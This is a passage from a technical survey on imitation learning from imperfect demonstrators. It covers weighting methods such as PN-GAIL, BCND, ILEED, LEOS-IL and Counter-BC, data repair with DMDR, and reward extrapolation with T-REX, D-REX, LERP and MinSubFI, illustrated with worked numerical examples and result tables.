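The scale of the reward is also constrained when an agent learns from several kinds of feedback at once. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies Jeon and colleagues' choice model to six kinds, including ratings and corrections. People may make more errors with one kind than with another. Suppose the true difference in reward between two options is 1, and a person has β = 2 when comparing clips but β = 0.5 when demonstrating. An algorithm that uses β = 1 for both will infer a difference of 2 from the comparisons and 0.5 from the demonstrations, and no single reward can fit both. Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β from data for each type of feedback. They found that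 this improved reward learning even when people's errors were systematic and the Boltzmann model was wrong.

They also found that comparisons reveal more than demonstrations when people act very suboptimally, even at the same β. One possible explanation is that a demonstrator chooses among many more options. If one of 1,000 possible trajectories has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, a person at β = 10 demonstrates the best one 96% of the time, which singles it out from all the others. At β = 1 the rate falls to 0.3%, because the 999 poor trajectories together have nearly all the probability. The same person would still choose correctly 73% of the time when comparing the best trajectory with any one of the others.

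## How can an agent imitate demonstrators of unequal skill?

An agent can imitate people without inferring what they want, but it needs to know which of their actions are worth copying. When demonstrators differ in skill, the recordings rarely show which ones these are. Suppose a delivery firm records 20 drivers to train a self-driving van. Some drive well, some are learners, and even the best sometimes drive badly. Behaviour cloning weights every recorded action equally, so the van will drive like a blend of all 20.

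Most remedies count some actions more than others. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, show that several of them minimize the same kind of loss,

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D} w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the set of recorded state-action pairs, $\pi_\theta$ is the learner's policy and $w$ is the weight of a pair. Plain cloning sets every weight to 1. Other methods take the weights from people who score the recordings, from agreement among the demonstrators, or from an estimate of each demonstrator's skill. A different approach keeps the bad actions and tries to correct them.

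### Weights from confidence scores

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, took their weights from Bayes' rule. Suppose an optimal policy produced a share α of the recorded pairs and a worse policy produced the rest. Each pair $x = (s,a)$ has a confidence $r(x)$, the probability that it came from the optimal policy. If $x$ makes up a share $p(x)$ of all the data, its share of the optimal data alone is

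$$p_{\text{opt}}(x) = \frac{r(x)\,p(x)}{\alpha}$$

Nobody can pick out the optimal data, but the average of any loss ℓ over them equals a weighted average over everything:

$$\sum_x p_{\text{opt}}(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\,\ell(x)$$

The weight is therefore $r(x)/\alpha$. Suppose two in every seven pairs have a confidence of 0.9 and the other five have 0.06. Then α, the average confidence, is 0.3, so the weights are 0.9/0.3 = 3 and 0.06/0.3 = 0.2. The high-confidence pairs now carry six sevenths of the total weight instead of two sevenths.

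Weighting makes the average less precise, because the result depends mostly on fewer pairs. In this example, 1,000 weighted pairs give about as precise an average as 385 equally weighted ones. Weighting also requires accurate scores. If annotators gave the poor pairs 0.3 instead of 0.06, those pairs would have 45% of the total weight instead of 14%.

Wu and colleagues applied the weight to *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which trains two networks, the agent's policy and a discriminator, against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the demonstrators', and the agent earns reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations. Unlike cloning, GAIL requires the agent to practise in the environment. Scoring every demonstrated pair would be laborious, so in the two-step version of the method people give confidence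 scores to only a sample. A classifier predicts the remaining scores, and weighted GAIL then trains on all the pairs.

*PN-GAIL* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that under this scheme a poor action can get a higher reward than a good one because demonstrators took it more often. Suppose that in some state they took a poor action, with confidence 0.2, five times as often as a good action, with confidence 0.8. Weighted by confidence, the poor action counts for 5 × 0.2 = 1 and the good one for 0.8. If this were the only state and the agent currently tried both actions equally often, the best possible discriminator would give the poor action a reward of 0.75 and the good one 0.64.

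Whether this is a mistake depends on what the scores mean. If $r$ is the probability that the optimal policy produced the pair, the "poor" action makes up more of the optimal data than the "good" one, and the weights are correct. But people who score actions may well grade their quality instead, in which case a score of 0.2 means that the action is bad, however often people take it. Liu and colleagues used normalized rewards as confidence scores in one of their own tests.

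PN-GAIL also learns from the bad part of the data. Its discriminator $D$ maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{agent}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb E_{x\sim p}\big[r(x)\log(1-D(x)) + (1-r(x))\log D(x)\big]$$

so a pair with confidence 0.2 counts as one fifth of a good example and four fifths of a bad one. The agent's reward is $-\log D(x)$, and with the best discriminator it cannot exceed $-\log(1-r(x))$. However common the poor action becomes, its reward stays below 0.22, while the limit for the good action is 1.61. In the example above the rewards become 0.13 for the poor action and 0.22 for the good one, which is the right order.

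Liu and colleagues also found a fault in the classifier that fills in the missing scores. When people have scored only 20% of the pairs, the classifier can keep reducing its original training loss by becoming more certain that a scored pair is optimal, even if the pair's score is slightly above 0.2. A rebalanced loss cut the average error of the predicted scores from 0.21 to 0.06 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

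PN-GAIL earned the highest return on all six simulated control tasks tested, with five runs each. On Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright, a half-trained policy had produced four fifths of the data. PN-GAIL's average return was −466, about two thirds of the way from a random policy (−1,201) to the optimal one (−117), while the best competing method reached −582. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the methods of Wu and colleagues did no better than GAIL without weights, possibly because the average confidence was low. Random errors in the scores lowered PN-GAIL's return on Pendulum only slightly, but annotators who consistently overrate poor driving would introduce a different kind of error. Liu and colleagues did not compare any of these methods with plain cloning.

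### Weights from agreement

Even without scores for the data, an algorithm can look for actions that demonstrators agree on. *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (BCND; Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021) trains a policy several times, weighting each state-action pair by the probability that the previous policy gave to the action.

A short calculation shows what this does. Suppose the demonstrators take action $a$ in state $s$ with frequency $q(a\mid s)$. A policy flexible enough to fit the weighted data exactly will make each action's new probability proportional to $q(a\mid s)$ times its old one. Starting from a plain clone, the probability after $k$ rounds is proportional to $q(a\mid s)^{k+1}$. With two possible actions, the probability of the good one changes as follows:

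| Good action's share of the data | Plain clone | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 9 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The reweighting amplifies whichever action is most common. When most of the data are bad in the same way, BCND therefore does worse than plain cloning, which would have acted well 40% of the time.

The good action doesn't have to make up a majority of the data if the mistakes are scattered. If it makes up 30% and ten different mistakes make up 7% each, its probability rises to 65% after one round and 89% after two. This fits Sagheb and Losey's simulations, in which BCND sometimes beat their own method when demonstrators usually acted optimally and otherwise added random errors, but not with other kinds of error.

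Even with mostly clean data, BCND, which uses several policies at once, can do little better than pooling the outputs of ordinary behavioral cloning policies. In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) added random noise to a fifth of the recorded states and a fifth of the actions on FetchPick, a task in which a robot arm lifts an object to a target. BCND succeeded in 52.9% of attempts, and five pooled behavioral cloning policies succeeded in 51.4%. Both figures are averages over five runs of 100 attempts, and BCND's success rate had a standard deviation of 12.7 points between runs.

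Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2021), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, also rely on most demonstrations being good, but their agent practises in the environment. Their method, RIL-Co, trains a discriminator partly on labels that the learning system generates itself. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, explain why RIL-Co struggles when at least half of the data are bad. Separating the demonstrations from other behaviour is then no longer a good substitute for separating good behaviour from bad. Once some of the self-generated labels are wrong, training on them causes the discriminator to make more mistakes.

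### Weights from each demonstrator's skill

A record of who gave each demonstration offers another clue. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) use it in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (ILEED). As Pan and colleagues describe the method, demonstrator $i$ mixes an optimal policy $\pi^*$ with random choice:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal A|}$$

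Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $\rho_i(s)$ is the demonstrator's expertise in state $s$. With four actions, one of them best, someone with an expertise of 0.8 chooses the best action 85% of the time, and someone with 0.2 chooses it 40% of the time. Expertise depends on the state, so a driver can be good on motorways and poor at parking. ILEED learns a numerical description of each state and each demonstrator, computes expertise from the two, and fits all of these together with the policy to maximize the probability of the recordings. It assigns high expertise to demonstrators who consistently follow a common policy, which gives their actions more influence on that policy.

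ILEED's weak point is its assumption that errors are random. Random errors would rarely make a demonstrator take every left turn too wide, so ILEED can mistake a consistent bad habit like this for skill. It also has trouble estimating expertise when demonstrators visit different parts of the environment, because it then has few shared situations in which to compare them.

Knowing who gave each demonstration may matter a lot. Sagheb and Losey tested a simplified version of ILEED that lacked this information. On a task where two cars cross a junction, their own method beat it by 144% and plain cloning by 10%, so weighting by expertise did much worse than not weighting. But with recordings of six people operating a robot arm, the simplified version did slightly better than plain cloning.

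Pan and colleagues replace ILEED's random choices with an unknown, poor policy that all demonstrators share and that need not be random. In their model, a fraction $\alpha_i$ of demonstrator $i$'s pairs comes from the optimal policy and the rest from the poor one. Their method, LEOS-IL, trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each pair, then uses the predictions to infer which pairs are good.

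Take two drivers who supply equal amounts of data, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The first driver produced 90% of the good pairs and 10% of the poor ones. If $f(x)$ is the probability that a pair is good, then

$$P(\text{driver 1}\mid x) = 0.9\,f(x) + 0.1\,(1-f(x)) = 0.1 + 0.8\,f(x)$$

A classifier that gives driver 1 a probability of 70% implies that the pair is good with probability 0.75. If the drivers were equally skilled, their identities would give no information about whether a pair is good. If only 15% of driver 1's pairs and 5% of driver 2's are good, the probability of driver 1 ranges only from 0.47 for a poor pair to 0.75 for a good one, so small errors in the classifier cause much larger errors in $f$.

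The real shares are unknown, so LEOS-IL begins with random guesses. It trains the classifier, re-estimates each demonstrator's share as the fraction of their pairs with $f$ above one half, and repeats. The recordings alone can't show which pairs are good, because swapping "good" and "poor" throughout and replacing every $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$ fits the data equally well. Anna's choices posed a similar problem, since they fitted both a reward function and its opposite. An expert therefore has to check a few pairs. Pan and colleagues used five checks and found that a single check gave similar results on Ant.

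The same data could also arise if everything driver 1 did were optimal and everything driver 2 did were poor. Pan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that some pairs could only have come from the optimal policy and others only from the poor one.

After this offline stage, the agent practises in the environment with $-\log(1-f(x))$ as its reward. LEOS-IL keeps updating $f$ and treats the agent's behaviour as poor. This is reasonable early on, but as the agent improves, its behaviour becomes hard to distinguish from the good demonstrations. The method therefore stops relabelling the demonstrations once the labels settle. The average return on Ant was 6,085 with this step and 2,130 without it.

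Pan and colleagues simulated six demonstrators with shares from 0.1 to 0.9, each supplying 5,000 pairs drawn from a fully trained policy and an early version of it. Half the data were good overall. The table gives returns averaged over five runs:

| Task | Plain cloning | RIL-Co | ILEED | LEOS-IL | Fully trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,342 | 102 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,318 | 1,632 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 15,948 |
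| Swimmer | 21 | 29 | 17 | 305 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 308 | 1,187 | 440 | 3,959 | 5,639 |

ILEED did little better than plain cloning, and it did worse on HalfCheetah. RIL-Co failed badly on Ant but beat both ILEED and plain cloning on Walker2d. When only a tenth of the data were good, with shares between 0.05 and 0.15, LEOS-IL still scored 5,932 on Ant and 2,962 on Walker2d.

LEOS-IL's lead is as large as it is partly because of how the methods were compared. LEOS-IL practises in the environment, while cloning and ILEED do not. The returns are also averaged over the last five saved versions of each policy, which hurts cloning because it often got worse late in training. On Swimmer, the best version of the cloned policy had a return of 329, higher than LEOS-IL's 305, although finding that version requires the true reward. On Ant, the best cloned version had a return of 2,089, and LEOS-IL's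 was still nearly three times as high.

LEOS-IL treats a fixed fraction of the demonstrations as good during training, and Pan and colleagues also gave it an advantage by setting this fraction to the true value. On Ant with a tenth of the data good, raising the fraction from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the return from 5,932 to 1,757, while lowering it to 0.05 made almost no difference. A low guess is therefore safer when the true fraction is unknown. The simulated demonstrators also matched the model exactly because all six shared one poor policy, whereas six people with different bad habits would not match it.

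### Repairing the demonstrations

Giving a bad action a low weight throws away whatever else the recording contains. If a sensor glitch spoils the record of an arm's position, the action taken at that moment may still be correct, and it says something about where the arm was. The method of Chen and colleagues, DMDR, uses this link between states and actions to repair the data before cloning:

1. Two autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct them, learn compact descriptions of the states and the actions. An outlier test then compares how crowded each description's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. The half of the states that look least unusual count as clean, and likewise for the actions.
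2. Two diffusion models, which learn to remove noise in small steps, train on the pairs in which both parts look clean. One reconstructs a state from its action and the other an action from its state.
3. Another pair of networks estimates how much noise each suspect value contains. DMDR leaves lightly affected values alone and restores the others. It discards a pair if both parts are suspect.

The outlier test compares each value only with its neighbours because rare actions can be essential. For example, a robot arm closes its gripper only briefly, so a test that rejected all unusual values would remove the grasp.

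On FetchPick, Chen and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the states and actions with several kinds of noise. The success rates average five runs of 100 attempts:

| Noise | Plain cloning | Cloning after DMDR |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (mostly small errors) | 44.4% | 90.5% |
| Laplacian (more large errors) | 54.0% | 87.4% |
| Uniform | 74.8% | 72.0% |
| Gaussian plus a constant offset | 8.8% | 76.4% |
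| Uniform plus a constant offset | 0.0% | 35.8% |

Uniform noise spreads the corrupted values evenly, so few of them are outliers. The offset affected only a fifth of the values, so DMDR's large gains in that case don't show that it can correct systematic errors. If a sensor always read 0.4 too high, every value would be wrong by the same amount and none would look unusual.

The gains on other tasks were smaller. Success rose from 68.0% to 79.6% when the arm had to push the object. On a task that involves turning a block in a robotic hand, with 40% of states and actions corrupted, it rose from 45.6% to 51.7%. The return on Walker rose from 4,457 to 5,066, a gain smaller than either method's standard deviation between runs. Repair can also hurt performance. On Walker, restoring every suspect value, including the lightly affected ones, gave a return of 4,261, lower than that of plain cloning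 on the noisy data.

DMDR also needs most of the data to be clean, and Chen and colleagues note that it is not designed to correct demonstrations that are recorded accurately but performed badly. For example, if a learner driver turned too wide at every junction, DMDR would count those turns as clean.

Sagheb and Losey's method, Counter-BC, is meant for clumsy performances. It assumes that the action a person intended lies within some distance Δ of the one they took, and it lets the policy choose any action in that range. If $C(s,a)$ is the set of these alternatives and $\hat\pi_\theta$ is the policy restricted to the set, the loss is

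$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}\Big[H(\hat\pi_\theta) - \log\!\!\sum_{a'\in C(s,a)}\!\!\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)\Big]$$

The first term is the entropy, which is low when the policy puts most of its probability on one action. The second term is low when the policy puts most of its probability inside the set. Neither term favours the recorded action over nearby ones. Suppose a driver steers at 8°, 13° and 9° at three successive points in a steady bend. If Δ is 3°, a constant 10.5° is within range of all three. Because neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar states, the policy is likely to learn a smooth steering angle like this instead of reproducing the wobble.

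At Δ = 0 the method reduces to plain cloning. If Δ is very large, almost any consistent policy is acceptable, including one that ignores the road. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5 when actions are scaled to a maximum size of 1, with higher values for less skilled teachers. In their tests with human data, a Δ that was too large could make Counter-BC perform worse than plain cloning. The method also can't correct an error that all the drivers share. If everyone turns 3° too wide, every range shifts by 3°, and the loss does not correct the error.

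One advantage of Counter-BC is that it has been tested on demonstrations from real people. Sagheb and Losey asked 20 participants to drive through the junction, balance a pole on a cart and race a car around a track, and they also ran simulated demonstrators on the same tasks. They took a fourth set of demonstrations from Robomimic, an existing collection in which six people of differing skill operated a robot arm. Over 50 runs, Counter-BC improved on plain cloning by 10% at the junction, 39% on the cart, 2,370% on the track and 21% on the robot arm. The track improvement is probably so large mainly because the clone drove so badly.

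The same participants also each spent two minutes teaching a real robot arm to play air hockey. After 50 rounds of training per method, the arm hit the puck significantly more often with Counter-BC than with plain cloning, BCND or the simplified ILEED. But all the participants were trying to teach the same thing. When demonstrators have different goals, Sagheb and Losey expect the policy to collapse onto one of those goals.

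### What each method needs

The table lists what each method requires and how much it gained over plain cloning. The gains come from different tests, so the table can't be used to rank all the methods. Only two groups of results are directly comparable. Pan and colleagues tested RIL-Co, ILEED and LEOS-IL on the same data, and Chen and colleagues tested BCND and DMDR on the same noisy FetchPick demonstrations. Scores for Ant and Walker2d are returns, and those for FetchPick are success rates.

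| Method | What it must be given | Errors in the test data | Result against plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted GAIL | Confidence scores for some pairs; access to the environment | Pairs from weaker policies | No comparison in Liu and colleagues |
| PN-GAIL | The same | Pairs from weaker policies; random errors in the scores | No comparison |
| BCND | Data in which the good action is the most common | Gaussian noise on 20% of states and actions | FetchPick: 52.9%, against 51.4% for five pooled clones (5 runs; Chen and colleagues) |
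| RIL-Co | A good majority; access to the environment | Half the pairs from an early policy | Ant: 102 against 1,342; Walker2d: 1,187 against 308 (5 runs; Pan and colleagues) |
| ILEED | The identity of each demonstrator | The same | Ant: 1,428 against 1,342; Walker2d: 440 against 308 (5 runs) |
| LEOS-IL | The identity of each demonstrator; access to the environment; one to five expert checks; an estimate of the good share | The same, and a version with 90% of pairs from the early policy | Ant: 6,085 against 1,342; Walker2d: 3,959 against 308 (5 runs, half the pairs good) |
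| DMDR | A clean majority | Noise of several kinds on 20% or 40% of states and actions | FetchPick: 90.5% against 44.4% (5 runs, Gaussian noise) |
| Counter-BC | A shared goal; a suitable Δ | Real people's errors; simulated noise | Robomimic arm: 21% better (50 runs; Sagheb and Losey) |

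## How can an agent outperform its demonstrators?

Pure imitation ties an agent to the level of its teachers. For methods that match feature counts, the limit is exact. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot f$, and the agent's expected feature counts equal the demonstrators' average, $\bar f_D$. Then

$$\mathbb E_\pi[w\cdot f] = w\cdot \mathbb E_\pi[f] = w\cdot \bar f_D$$

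so the agent earns the demonstrators' average return, whatever the weights are. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, add that behaviour cloning can beat the demonstrators only to the extent that the best prediction of their actions happens to be a better policy. This does occur, because a clone can smooth out scattered mistakes. On HalfCheetah, their clone had a return of 1,283, compared with 686 for demonstrations held back from training. On Walker2d it had 526 against 891 (three runs each).

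An agent can outperform its demonstrators in two ways. It can infer what they were trying to achieve and pursue that goal further than they did, or it can start from their demonstrations and correct them through its own experience.

### Extrapolating from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, took the first route. Their method, T-REX, needs demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. It has three steps:

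1. Take pairs of demonstrations with different ranks and cut a shorter clip from each.
2. Train a neural network that scores individual states, so that the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration gets the higher total. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss for preference labels, with the ranking in place of a teacher's judgement.
3. Train a policy by reinforcement learning on the learned reward, with no further human input.

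The second step uses some wrong labels, since a clip from a good demonstration may show that demonstration's worst moment. Brown, Goo and colleagues found that T-REX tolerates modest errors in the ranking. It could also learn without a human ranking, using attempts from a learner that was improving at a task and ranking later attempts as better.

A ranking of demonstrations shows the direction of improvement, which the demonstrations alone do not. Suppose three demonstrations of a running robot cover 2, 4 and 6 metres, and a person ranks them in that order. A policy cloned from all three will cover about 4 metres on average. A reward of 1 per metre fits the ranking well, since it gives a probability of 0.88 that each demonstration beats the next one down and 0.98 that the best beats the worst. This reward keeps increasing past 6 metres, so an agent trained to maximise it will run 10 metres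 if it can.

But the ranking may also fit a reward for something else. Suppose the robot leans further forward the faster it runs, by 10°, 20° and 30° in the three demonstrations. A reward of 2 for every 10° of lean then gives them exactly the same scores:

| Behaviour | Distance | Lean | Score for distance | Score for lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst demonstration | 2 m | 10° | 2 | 2 |
| Middle demonstration | 4 m | 20° | 4 | 4 |
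| Best demonstration | 6 m | 30° | 6 | 6 |
| Running fast and upright | 10 m | 10° | 10 | 2 |
| Falling on its face | 1 m | 90° | 1 | 18 |

Both rewards have the same training loss, so we can't tell from the data which one is correct. An agent trained on the second will learn to fall over. Averaging the two rewards doesn't fix this, because falling still scores 9.5 and running only 6. More rankings of similar demonstrations wouldn't help either, because distance and lean would still rise together. The person would have to rank some behaviour where they don't, such as a slow run with a deep lean.

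### Rankings made by adding noise

Ranking takes human effort, and Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, replaced it with an assumption. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrations and then makes the clone worse on purpose. If $\pi_0$ is the clone and $U$ picks actions at random, the degraded policy is

$$\pi_\eta(a\mid s) = \eta\,U(a) + (1-\eta)\,\pi_0(a\mid s)$$

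D-REX records trajectories from a clone of the demonstrator at several noise levels η, where η is the fraction of the clone's actions that are random. It ranks the trajectories from noisiest (worst) to cleanest (best) and trains a reward on the ranking, as T-REX does. If performance improves steadily as η falls from 0.9 to 0, the learned reward may extend the trend to behaviour better than the clone's.

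Pan and colleagues object that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex environments. If a robot trained by behavioral cloning gets stuck pushing against a door frame, a few random actions could free it. D-REX would then rank the better trajectory lower because it contains more noise.

Even if adding noise always makes performance worse, D-REX can still learn the demonstrators' systematic errors. If all the demonstrators take left turns too wide, the cloned policy will too, and random actions will disrupt this habit along with the good ones. Wide turns will therefore be most common in the trajectories that D-REX ranks highest, and the learned reward may favour them. Adding noise helps distinguish the demonstrators' typical behaviour from random action, but it can't identify which of their habits they would rather not have.

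D-REX also ignores how far apart two noise levels are. It treats a comparison of 0.05 with 0.10 as the same kind of evidence as 0.05 with 0.95, although the first pair may differ very little in quality. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) instead fits a curve of performance against noise. It first uses inverse reinforcement learning to get a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting trajectories with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. It uses this curve to train a new reward function, so that each trajectory's total reward matches the curve's value at its noise level. The curve averages out errors in individual scores and shows where extra noise reduces performance most. But it is still fitted to the rough reward's scores, so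 a bias that affects all of them will carry over to the new reward.

Huo, Wang and Xu (2023) note in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning* that this curve must be refitted for every environment. Their method, LERP, keeps the pairwise loss of D-REX but divides the difference in predicted reward by $\sqrt{\log\eta_i-\log\eta_j}$, where $\eta_i$ is the higher noise level. To be equally confident about both pairs above, the reward model must then predict a reward gap about twice as large between 0.05 and 0.95 as between 0.05 and 0.10. On new pairs of trajectories with similar noise levels, LERP assigned the higher reward to the less noisy one 82.0% of the time, compared with 76.3% for D-REX.

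### When extrapolation can succeed

A short calculation gives a basic condition for beating the demonstrators. Suppose the learned reward is never wrong by more than ε in any step. It then misjudges the discounted return of any policy by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the policy that looks best under the learned reward falls short of the true optimum by at most twice that amount. If $V^*$ is the optimal return and $V^D$ the demonstrators' average, the agent is certain to beat them when

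$$V^* - V^D > \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the demonstrators' return must be more than 4 below the optimum, so poor demonstrators are easier to beat if the learned reward is equally accurate. This accuracy may be hard to achieve, because the reward must be accurate to within ε in the states that a much better policy would visit, and poor demonstrations may contain few of them.

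Huo and colleagues reach a related condition by treating suboptimality as noise in the demonstrator's perception of reward. Each time the demonstrator chooses, every action's reward appears to be

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + b\,\epsilon$$

where $b$ sets the size of the error and $\epsilon$ is a fresh draw from a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest of many random values. The demonstrator takes whichever action looks best in the long run. To a good approximation, the result is the Boltzmann formula, applied to the return that each action would lead to, with $\beta=(1-\gamma)/b$. Someone who always does what seems best, but misperceives the rewards at random, therefore behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person.

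Their theorem guarantees that the agent beats the demonstrators if

$$V^*(s)-V^D(s) > \frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\mathbb E_{s\sim d^*}\big[\Phi(s)-\beta\,\Psi(s)\big]}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $d^*$ describes the states that an optimal policy visits, and Φ and Ψ are positive quantities that depend on the optimal returns. The β in this formula belongs to the learned policy and is high when the learned reward is accurate. Outperforming the demonstrators is easier when they perform worse, when the task is shorter, and when the learned reward is closer to the true reward. Unlike the earlier analysis for D-REX, this analysis does not assume that the reward is linear in known features.

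The theorem is of little use for checking a particular task. At γ = 0.99, the values of two policies can differ by at most $200R_{\max}$, while the factor in front of the square root is about $28{,}000R_{\max}$, so the condition can hold only if the square root is below 0.0071.

Huo and colleagues also tested how well the learned rewards extrapolate. They trained agents partway on the true reward to produce the demonstrations, and a better agent to produce trajectories that the reward model had not seen. The table gives the correlation between the true return and the return predicted by D-REX's reward, followed by the average returns of the trained policies over nine runs:

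| Task | Correlation on the demonstrations | Correlation on better trajectories | Return of the clone | Return of D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.75 | 0.79 | 393 | 908 |
| Hopper | 0.99 | −0.91 | 973 | 1,541 |
| Ant | 0.73 | 0.95 | 697 | 395 |
| Walker2d | 0.83 | −0.07 | 233 | 1,494 |
| Humanoid | 0.14 | 0.88 | 201 | 437 |

On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the learned reward correlated almost perfectly with the quality of the demonstrations but ranked the better trajectories in almost exactly the wrong order. Success on the ranked data is therefore no evidence that a reward extrapolates. Yet the agent trained on this reward did much better than the clone, while on Ant, where the reward seemed to extrapolate well, the agent did worse. One likely reason is that an agent seeks out the states that score highest under its learned reward, and these may not appear in either set of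 trajectories. Pan and colleagues make the same criticism of T-REX and D-REX, which both fix the reward before the agent starts training.

LERP's reward was also inaccurate for the better Hopper trajectories (a correlation of −0.62), but its agent still achieved a return of 2,809. Across five simulated robots and seven Atari games, LERP beat the best demonstration on nine of the 12 tasks.

### Beating each demonstration on every count

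Shah, Agadakos and colleagues avoid learning a reward. They start from the theory of *satisficing*, in which people facing a hard task look for a result that is acceptable to them rather than the best possible one. Someone who lands a spacecraft without crashing may be satisfied even if the descent was slow and jerky. What counts as acceptable is unknown and can change from one attempt to the next.

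Their method, MinSubFI, requires a list of features that are costs, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation. If the agent has less of every cost than a demonstration does, it is better under any positive weighting of them, so nobody needs to know the weights. For a trajectory ξ and a demonstration $\tilde\xi$, training minimizes the *subdominance*,

$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \alpha_k\,[f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)]+1\big)$$

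where $f_k$ is the amount of cost $k$ and $\alpha_k$ sets the margin by which the agent has to win. Take a demonstration with costs of 3 and 2, and set both $\alpha_k$ to 1. An agent with costs of 1 and 1 has a subdominance of 0. An agent with costs of 0 and 5 has a subdominance of 4, because a perfect score on one count cannot make up for a bad one on another. This protects against the failure in the running example, provided that leaning is on the list of costs. Poor demonstrations also lose their influence without anyone having to identify them, since the agent soon beats them by the full margin and they add nothing more to the loss.

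The tests used 100 demonstrations per task. For the last row of the table, non-expert players steered the lander with a game controller. All the other demonstrations came from a partly trained policy. The returns are averages over three runs, and the second T-REX column is for a version that built its reward from the same cost features as MinSubFI:

| Task | Held-out demonstrations | Clone | T-REX | T-REX with cost features | MinSubFI |
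|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 116 | 70 | 199 | 199 | 198 |
| Lunar Lander | 113 | 164 | −171 | 195 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 671 | 1,335 | 2,657 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,283 | 1,017 | 1,535 | 1,591 |
| Walker2d | 891 | 526 | 20 | 90 | 1,688 |
| Lunar Lander, human players | 173 | −75 | −569 | −310 | 193 |

T-REX beat the demonstrations on three of the five simulated tasks and failed badly on the other two. On cart-pole, its agent kept the pole upright and got a near-perfect score, but it moved the cart sideways far more than the demonstrators had, which they might not have accepted.

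MinSubFI beat the average demonstration in every row, but the result with human players is fragile. The margin is only 20 points, and four other versions of the method scored between −487 and 6 on the same data. The lowest score came from a version that learned its own cost features from preferences between demonstrations. The method's success therefore depends heavily on a designer who can list the right costs in advance, which is some of the work that learning from demonstrations was supposed to avoid.

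### Letting experience correct the demonstrations

When the environment supplies the true reward, the agent does not have to infer what the demonstrators wanted. The demonstrations only save it from discovering everything by trial and error.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. The agent first trains on the demonstrations alone. It then practises in the environment and learns from a mixture of its own experience and the demonstrations. One part of the loss makes the estimates agree with the rewards. Another part applies only to demonstrated actions $a_E$:

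$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+\ell(a_E,a)\big]-Q(s,a_E)$$

where ℓ is 0 for the demonstrated action and a fixed margin for every other. This pushes the value of the demonstrated action above the rest. Without it, the agent might overestimate actions that nobody took, because the recordings contain no evidence against them.

The margin also pushes the agent to repeat the demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose the demonstrated action is really worth 5 and another is worth 6, with a margin of 0.8. Even when the agent estimates both values correctly, the margin loss is 6 + 0.8 − 5 = 1.8, so it still pushes the agent towards the worse action, against the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2018) therefore drops the imitation loss and uses the same reward-based objective on the demonstrations and during practice, so a poor action gets no credit for having been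 demonstrated. It also normalizes the values across actions, which keeps the values of actions that nobody tried low.

*Offline reinforcement learning* does without practice and learns from a fixed set of recordings that include rewards. It can beat every demonstrator by combining parts of different recordings. Suppose two van drivers travel from a depot to a customer and pass the same junction on the way:

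| | Depot to junction | Junction to customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 10 min | 30 min | 40 min |
| Driver 2 | 25 min | 12 min | 37 min |
| Clone of both | 17.5 min on average | 21 min on average | 38.5 min on average |
| Best combination | 10 min | 12 min | 22 min |

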